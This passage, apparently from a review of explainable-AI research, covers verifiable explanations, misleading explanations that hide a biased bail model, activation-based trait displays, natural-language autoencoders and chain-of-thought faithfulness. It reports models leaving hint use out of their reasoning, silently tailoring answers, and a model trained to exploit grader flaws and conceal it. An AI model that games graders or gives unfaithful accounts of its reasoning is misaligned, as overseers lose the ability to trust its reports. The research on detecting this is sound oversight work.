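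In these experiments, the net effect on accuracy was about zero for the students' grades and incomes, slightly positive for the medical cases and negative for the innovations. In all of them, a written explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Whether that helps depends mainly on how good the AI is, so the explanation has the same effect as a message telling people to trust the AI.

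### When an explanation lets people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide a case only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They think many explanations fail because most only describe how the model reached its answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to helping someone decide, though they accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults or predict how a model will generalise.

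Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. How the AI found the path doesn't affect this check. Many mathematical puzzles are also hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

A simple calculation shows how much a check can be worth. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of mazes and a person working alone is right about 80%. If the person can recognise every mistake and then solves those mazes unaided, the two together are right in

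0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94%

of cases, far more than either alone. But if the explanation exposes only half the mistakes and leads the person to reject a tenth of the right answers, the figure falls to about 81%, hardly better than the person working without the AI. (Both figures assume that the mazes the person has to redo are no harder than average.)

Even in a maze, checking the explanation can show that the AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may still exist. If the AI says there is no way through, it has no path to highlight, so the user may have to search the whole maze.

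Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's advice, and by whether people given explained advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| Could people verify the answer? | Tasks | Combination better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, as in mazes, trivia and questions about a text | 5 | 5 |
| No, as in predicting reoffending, income or share prices | 24 | 3, where advice without explanations did so too |

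Two of the three exceptions are the tasks from Bansal and colleagues. The pattern is striking, but it doesn't independently test the theory, because Fok and Weld proposed it to explain these results and decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. A better test would classify the tasks before anyone ran the experiments. The newer results do fit the theory. Marusich and colleagues found no benefit when people predicted whether a student would pass, which nobody can verify from a paragraph about study habits.

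In such tasks, people can check the model's reasons but not its answer. A doctor can confirm that a pneumonia patient's temperature is normal, as the explanation says, and still not know whether the patient would survive at home. A lender can confirm an applicant's income but has to wait years to see whether the loan is repaid. Confirming these facts may even reassure people without good reason, because the facts would be equally true if the prediction were wrong. For these tasks, describing the kinds of cases where the model tends to fail may be more useful than any explanation of the individual case.

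Identifying a bird lies between the two extremes. Merlin is an app that names a bird from a photograph or a recording. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *"Help Me Help the AI"*, interviewed 20 of its users and showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. These included heat maps of the photograph, similar photographs, and explanations based on visible parts of the bird, such as its beak or wing markings. The users preferred the part-based explanations because they resembled the way people identify birds. They cared less about technical details than about information they could use, for instance to decide when to trust the app, take better photographs or become better birdwatchers.

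Such explanations may also be useful because users can check them. If the app's explanation is "white bars on the wing", the user can look for the bars on the bird and check in a field guide whether that species has them. With only a coloured patch over the wing, the user wouldn't know what to look for.

The interviews recorded preferences, and preference is a poor guide to performance here too. An earlier image-classification experiment, also led by Kim and listed by Fok and Weld, tested explanations that matched parts of an image to typical examples of those parts. People tended to trust those explanations even when the model had named the wrong class. A label such as "white bars" helps only if the bird in the photograph has the bars and similar species don't, but many birds have them.

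### Giving people evidence about the case

If people need to check an AI's answer, a designer can give them evidence about the case instead of an explanation of the model. Yang and colleagues (2023) tried this for medicine in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*. They first studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions and found that they often refer to published research. They then built a prototype that uses GPT-3 to find studies relevant to an AI's suggestion, including studies that count against it.

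A clinician can read the studies and judge how well they apply to the patient without knowing anything about the model. Clinicians from three areas of medicine tried the prototype and responded encouragingly, but the evaluation did not establish that it improved their decisions. The work also raised the concern that relying on such tools could erode clinicians' skills.

Such a tool could have cast doubt on the pneumonia model's asthma rule if it had searched for contrary evidence. But research findings concern groups of patients, so a sound study may not apply to a patient who is older or sicker than the people in it.

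In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller goes further and proposes leaving out the recommendation. In his approach, *evaluative AI*, the person names the possible answers and the system lists the evidence for and against each one. A recommendation encourages people to accept or reject a single answer, often before they have thought about the others. Without one to follow, they have to use the evidence to choose an answer themselves.

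One way to build these lists is to calculate the weight of evidence that each finding e gives to a hypothesis H:

weight = log [ P(e | H) / P(e | not H) ]

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose a patient has one finding that is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, and another that is half as common. Their weights are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If the findings are independent once we know whether the patient has pneumonia, the weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.5. This would raise a 20% chance of pneumonia to about 27%.

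Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this version in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who received an explanation, with or without a recommendation. They also relied less on the model, but they departed from it slightly more often when it was right (under-reliance).

This is among the more promising results on explanations, but it comes from a single line of research by people who developed the approach. Weighing evidence also takes effort, and the evaluators in the innovation experiment might have skimmed the lists because they had to review many proposals quickly. Like predictions, the weights come from data, so they can contain the same errors. In the pneumonia records, asthma would appear as evidence that a patient will survive, though a doctor would see it listed and could object.

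### How a true explanation can hide a bad model

Verifying an answer protects the decision about one case but does not show that the model is sound. Even so, people often take a good explanation as a reason to trust the model in general.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *"How do I fool you?"* how easily explanations can mislead people into trusting a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which people with legal training would find unacceptable. They then wrote explanations that replaced those features with others correlated with them. Participants with backgrounds in law and criminal justice were far more willing to trust the model after seeing these misleading explanations than after ones that mentioned race and gender.

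The misleading explanations predicted the model's outputs well, so measuring their fidelity would not have exposed them. The participants knew the law and presumably judged correctly that the features they saw were acceptable, but they had no way to find out what the explanations had omitted.

Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as lending officers and could ask why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. Participants often chose not to see the explanation, which could have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. They avoided it most when their own bonus depended on whether the loans were repaid.

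An explanation can hide a fault even when nobody intends to deceive. The COVID-19 networks that used the letters in the corner of the chest X-ray are one example, and a network that detects collapsed lungs is another. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In a widely used collection of X-rays, most images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) found that a network trained on these images had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain, but only 0.77 for patients without one, who are untreated and most need the diagnosis.

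Suppose a hospital adds a language model that explains each of the network's results in a radiologist's terms. The network reports a collapsed lung for a patient with a drain, and the language model cites signs from its textbook knowledge, such as a visible edge of the lung with no blood vessels beyond it. The patient does have a collapsed lung, so those signs may well be present. If they are, a radiologist who checks the image will find both the explanation and the answer correct, even though the explanation omits the drain, which may have determined the network's output.

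The problem doesn't depend on the language model making a mistake. An explainer that receives only the case x and the output y can base its explanation on nothing else:

explanation = E(x, y)

One network might look for the edge of the lung and another for the drain. Whenever they give the same output for the same image, the explainer will give the same explanation for both. (If its wording varies at random, it will vary in the same way for both.) The explanation therefore contains no information about which network the hospital has bought. A more knowledgeable explainer would not help, because it would only describe the disease better.

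The failure appears when the disease is present without the shortcut, as in an untreated patient with a collapsed lung. The network may then report a healthy lung, and an explainer told to justify that result can mention the normal heart and the clear lung bases. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, although the model does not. The paper adds that even data scientists confuse "why did the system deny me credit?" with "why am I not creditworthy?" An explanation built from domain knowledge answers only the second question.

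Experts may be especially easy to reassure in this way. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Han and colleagues (2023), who found that lay people based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched their prior knowledge. Ramachandram and colleagues see the experts' response as a bias that comes with expertise, and argue that people should establish that an explanation is faithful before asking whether it agrees with what they know.

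That order seems right, but the experts' habit is also useful. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted their knowledge. When a faithful explanation contradicts accepted medicine, that is good evidence that either the model or the medicine is wrong. Agreement is good evidence for the model only if the explanation is faithful, because an explainer that draws on textbooks will agree with them whatever the model does.

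Explanations can affect both primary care physicians and lay people badly. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) suggests that adding explanations to AI advice can sometimes do more harm than good. It reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which both groups looked at images of skin.

Reading an explanation more carefully will not reveal a hidden shortcut, but several checks of the model and the explainer can:

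- Engineers can edit the case. If they remove the drain from the image and the network changes its answer, the drain mattered. If they remove the visible edge of the lung and the answer stays the same, the explanation cited a reason the network did not need.
- They can compare accuracy between groups of patients that separate the shortcut from the disease, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. Someone has to suspect the drain first.
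- They can give the explainer a false output. If it defends "healthy lung" as fluently as "collapsed lung" for the same image, its fluency is no evidence for either.
- Researchers who test the system on users can include cases in which the AI is wrong, and report how often people follow it in those cases.

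## What do users gain from seeing a model's internal states?

An explainer that receives only a case and an output cannot reveal a hidden shortcut, so several research teams have shown users readings from inside the model. The readings appear in everyday words such as "empathy" and need no technical training to follow. In experiments, people who saw such a display estimated its readings more accurately than people who did not. It is unknown whether they understood the chatbot better than they would have with an equally detailed display based only on its text.

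### How a trait becomes a number

Many traits of a language model correspond roughly to a direction in its activations. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab use such directions to score chatbots on traits like empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For empathy, the second study's method works like this:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
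2. The same model writes 40 questions about situations such as a close friend losing a job. The chatbot answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 400 responses.
3. Another language model rates the responses, and the researchers discard those that do not express the requested trait.
4. The researchers average the chatbot's activations over the empathetic responses, do the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v.
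5. When a user sends a message, the system takes the activations a at the end of that message, just before the chatbot replies, and calculates a score:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a · v means multiplying the matching entries of a and v and adding the results, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for empathetic responses and (1, −1) for unempathetic ones. Then v = (3, 4) and ‖v‖² = 9 + 16 = 25.

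| Activation | a · v | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic average (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Unempathetic average (1, −1) | −1 | −0.04 |
| New message (3, −1) | 5 | 0.20 |

The two averages always differ by exactly 1, so one unit of the score is the difference between them. The first study's formula divides by ‖v‖ instead, which changes the unit but not the direction.

The system then rescales the scores so that people can compare traits, and labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic". These labels can mislead because the formula doesn't ensure that zero is halfway between the two averages. In the example, the new message's score is much closer to the unempathetic average, yet the display would label the chatbot mildly empathetic.

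### Designing a chatbot with the display

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predict how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Some then saw a sunburst, a circular chart with a wedge for each trait, while the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

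The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. But their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. They couldn't know what score a rating of 7 out of 10 should correspond to, and the researchers acknowledge that the rating scale may have exaggerated the errors.

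Participants rated the sunburst's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their prompts about as often as the other group and ended up with similar chatbots. They were also no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. However, one participant noticed that the chart showed honesty as a low priority despite an explicit request for it, and reported that the chatbot then gave false information.

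The one difference was in trust, which averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the sunburst and 5.13 without it (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ between the groups, and this was the only significant result in ten such comparisons. If the display had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

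### Following a chatbot as it changes

A chatbot's behaviour can shift during a conversation, which a chart drawn from the system prompt cannot show. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, therefore tested an updating display with 246 people and six traits. Each person did one session without a display and then a second session in one of three conditions:

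- The control group saw only definitions of the traits.
- The static group saw a sunburst calculated from the system prompt, which never changed.
- The updating group saw a sunburst that changed after every message, a chart of each trait's history, and alerts marking the largest shift.

In each session, participants read the system prompt, predicted the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. The researchers put the ratings and the scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error:

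error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

The ratings after the chat were mainly compared with the average score over the whole conversation. The effect size d is again in standard deviations. It measures error, so a negative value means that people with the display, or with the more detailed display, did better.

| Comparison | Task | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either display against none | Predicting before the chat | −0.49 | < 0.001 |
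| Either display against none | Rating after the chat | −0.36 | 0.008 |
| Updating against static | Rating after the chat | −0.32 | 0.037 |

These improvements are modest. The benefit after the chat was mostly among people who talked to a role-playing chatbot, which was harder to predict than an ordinary assistant. The updating display beat the static one only when the researchers compared ratings with the average score. It had no significant advantage when they compared ratings with the final scores, even though only the updating group had seen those scores. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses.

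The display may also have kept users from becoming overconfident. The control group's self-rated ability to predict AI behaviour rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), although its accuracy had not improved. The groups with a display showed no such rise. Directly comparing the changes between groups would provide stronger evidence than a barely significant rise in one group.

### What counted as a correct answer

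In both studies, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the scores calculated from the activations. In the second study, two of the three groups saw these scores on the display. The sunburst chart was on the screen beside the rating form during the prediction task, so Karny and colleagues treat that task mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

The paper argues that participants did not simply copy the answer in their later ratings, because they had to judge the whole conversation. That does make the task harder, but someone could still do it well by remembering the charts and roughly averaging them. The result shows that people can read the display and remember what it showed. It does not show that they judged the chatbot's actual behaviour better, because no independent judges rated the conversations.

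One participant asked a chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, ignored the display, and found the replies "very kind and empathetic". The empathy score was negative on every turn, so the study counts the participant's top rating for empathy as the largest possible error. The activations may have reflected a coldness that was not apparent in the text, but the score may also have measured empathy poorly or had its zero in the wrong place.

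The first session raises the same doubt. Without a display, people's average error rose over ten minutes of conversation, from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-player. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing the chatbot's replies did not help people understand its underlying behaviour. But people normally learn how a chatbot behaves by talking to it, so if their judgements then agree less with a measure of its behaviour, the measure needs checking too.

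Neither study tested an equally detailed display based only on the model's text. A language model could have scored the same traits from each conversation, and the scores could have been shown in the same sunburst. The control groups saw only definitions, so the studies don't show whether the benefit came from access to internal states or would have come from any running summary of the chatbot's behaviour. Karny and colleagues decided against text-based scores because a model might flatter a user without this being visible in its reply. That is a good reason to test whether activations reveal such cases, but the experiment included no known examples.

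A fair test would give one group scores from the activations and another group scores from the text, then compare both groups' ratings with independent judgements of the conversations. Researchers could test for hidden tendencies by using a chatbot they had trained to have one.

### What "empathy" means on the chart

The sunburst combines the two kinds of explanation. It is based on the model's activations but describes behaviour, and it doesn't explain how the activations produce a reply. "Empathetic", like "protective factor" in the child-welfare tool, is a familiar word attached to a measurement, and users will assume it has its usual meaning.

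To validate the labels, the second study had a language model write system prompts asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people, one of them an author, rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average.

This is good evidence that the scores follow the chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence that they reflect the chatbot's replies, because the researchers did not compare the two in this test. The test also would not reveal a misplaced zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged. The topic of a conversation may also affect the scores. In one case, the empathy score fell to −0.65 when a participant began asking about personal finance, though that participant also found the chatbot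 uncaring.

The labels have been least convincing for the traits users most need to be warned about. In the first study, R² was 0.73 or higher for five traits, but only 0.56–0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). The second study improved the fit for sycophancy, but messages written to make the assistant more sycophantic raised that score by an average of only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. Either the messages didn't make the assistant much more sycophantic, or the score didn't capture the change.

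Both studies used small models, with 3 billion parameters in the first and 8 billion in the second. The second team rejected the first study's model because its conversations were too inconsistent for reliable analysis. The subtraction method can work on much larger models. Anthropic used a similar subtraction to find a direction in its model Claude Opus 4.6 for the belief that someone is testing it. But every new model needs its own directions and validation, which only someone with access to its activations can provide.

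### Showing users how the model sees them

An earlier display, TalkTuner, showed people a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). Users could check these estimates against what they knew about themselves, and change them. The estimates came from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise each attribute from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model.

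Nineteen people, most of them highly educated, used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Even when an estimate was wrong about the user, it could show how the chatbot had represented them. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had represented him as a woman. When he later set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had requested to eight days. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing such settings. Participants' trust rose when the estimates were right and often fell when they discovered stereotyping. This is closer to appropriate trust than the general rise in the first MIT study. Some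 participants were also uncomfortable with the chatbot profiling them, or worried about their privacy.

TalkTuner has better evidence that the internal states it reads affect the chatbot's answers, because it includes a causal test. Researchers shifted the activations towards one value of an attribute or its opposite and had the chatbot answer 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the direction of the shift in 93% to 100% of cases. However, the user study again did not compare the tool with a text-based alternative. Users could also look for bias by typing "I am a man", though several participants found a button much easier.

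### From activations to sentences

A chart can show only the traits its designers chose, but newer methods describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them. This helps users who know what to ask, but the trained model can also respond with a plausible guess.

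Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method at Anthropic uses two models. One turns an activation h into a text, and the other tries to rebuild h from that text alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

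FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of what always guessing h̄ would give.

The method works on large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

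### How researchers check the translations

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a shelf number can identify a library book without saying what it is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward truth, so they used several other checks:

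- They tested the translations in cases where they already knew some of what the activation should contain.
- They paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not communicating in a hidden code.
- They edited a text and used the change to alter the model's activations. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the translation changed the rhyme about half the time.
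- They compared claims about the conversation with the conversation itself. Many were false, and further training did not make them rarer.

General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately instead of relying on the overall reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training reward, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

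In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training, which made false ones less common. They also found that longer training kept improving reconstruction, but the translations revealed less about a model's mathematical methods or the period of a text. That supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because it shows that descriptions can become less useful as their reconstruction scores improve.

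The confidence an activation oracle expresses in writing can also be a poor guide to whether it is right, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept that an oracle doesn't mention may still be present in the activations.

### Do the translations add anything to the text?

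*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that the MIT studies lacked. It tested two earlier methods of translating internal states into text against a Llama model given only the original text. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the Llama model answered 64% correctly. The better translation method also scored 64%, and the other scored 38%.

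The team then taught a model facts about invented people, but the translator did not know these facts. Both methods scored zero on questions about them. When only the translator knew the facts, it reported them as if they had come from the other model's activations. These tests used models with about 8 billion parameters and predate Anthropic's method.

The newer translations do better in one such comparison. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a writer's age or native language, or the historical period of a text. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate with translations of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was given only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen was with either. Someone who wants to know about the writer would learn more by asking the stronger model, but its answer would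 not show what Qwen had inferred.

Users more often want to know what would change a chatbot's behaviour, and access to its internal states may not help with this. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods based on activations, including these translations, did no better than using the transcript alone.

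The best evidence that seeing a model's internal states helps comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors without access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had translations of the model's internal states. Without translations, they found it in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The translating model had started as a copy of the audited one, so its translations may have drawn on what it had already learned about the flaws. The translations still helped, but the auditors missed the motive in most attempts.

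None of these projects tested the translations on ordinary users. Each translation uses hundreds of words or word pieces to describe a single activation, so translating a whole conversation would take a lot of time and computation, whereas a trait score needs only one short calculation. Users could scroll up to check a translation's claims about the conversation, but not its claims about the model's reasoning. A trial with users should therefore include false translations and measure how often people believe them.

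## Do chatbots' explanations of themselves match what they compute?

Few people will ever see a readout of a model's activations. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer usually asks it, and the chatbot explains in ordinary language. Unlike a language model that explains a separate classifier, the chatbot is describing its own computation. Its explanation can be a good argument for the answer but a false account of how the chatbot produced it.

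### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The researchers traced the circuit that produced "95" and found two paths running in parallel:

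- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. It used what amounts to a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carried a 1.

An intervention supports this account. The same table entry was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the right year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

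The textbook explanation is still useful to the user, because anyone can work through its steps on paper and confirm that the answer is 95. It misleads only someone who relies on it to judge what else the model can do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a pupil who knows how to carry can add twenty-digit numbers. Claude's method needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. That is easy for a sum near 92, but for a twenty-digit sum the estimate would have to be almost exact.

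According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its predictions.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Claude had to answer in one word, so it wrote its explanation afterwards. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, text that works towards the answer. This text might be more faithful, because the model can use the written steps to produce its answer.

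Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought in 2023 by adding a bias to the question, such as a suggested answer. The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. Researchers now usually run the test like this:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

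In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to their prompts. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

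*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size, and also varied with the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
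| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

These higher rates do not show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same texts by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know which hints and judging method were used.

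Users who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the chain of thought. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers leave out most of the reasoning. Checking for these words is also a crude measure, since it would count a passage that mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

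### Cues in a user's email

People increasingly let chatbots search their email and notes, which can show the chatbot what answer the user would like. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views or other preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as the emails themselves.

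The researchers counted how often a model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. On all 15 models, this happened less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often with raw material than with a summary. They also calculated how often models adopted the preference without saying so:

silent adoption = c(1 − v)

The rate of silent adoption is c × (1 − v), where c is the share of answers that match the user's preference and v is the share of those matching answers where the decision appears in the reasoning. If half the answers match and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of them, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Depending on the model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool.

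Telling the models to name the source of everything relevant narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came mainly from a rise in silent adoption of evidence in the user's own message.

Some silent matches may be coincidences. Every scenario appeared with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time and have nothing to disclose. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on how the model received the evidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. But if tool results influence models less, more of the matches with tool results would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

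The team also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read both the answer and the reasoning. Reading the reasoning added at most 0.02 to the AUC and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints, which the strongest models do less and less. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. They propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, as it should if it gives the model's real criteria. This test doesn't depend on catching the model in a mistake.

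Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. A reader then predicts what the model will say about a younger patient with the same symptoms. Researchers compare the accuracy of such predictions with and without the explanation, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

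If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A negative gain means that the explanations misled readers.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five other language models read the explanations. Every tested model's explanations helped these readers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

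But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

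Most of the errors, unlike that example, did not look like concealed bias. In questions about people's income, explanations were misleading more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

People may benefit less than AI readers do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question twice, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, the result is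 similar to those of the experiments on written reasons for AI advice, in which the reasons also persuaded people more than they informed them.

Participants did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied to the new question. But a plausible detail could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

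This test measures whether an explanation lets users predict the model's answers to questions like the ones tested, which is often all they need. Like fidelity, it cannot show that the explanation describes the model's steps. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, even if Claude adds the numbers another way.

### Training models to describe themselves

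To check a chatbot's claim about what influenced its answer, researchers can change the prompt and run the model again. They can also use the results as training data.

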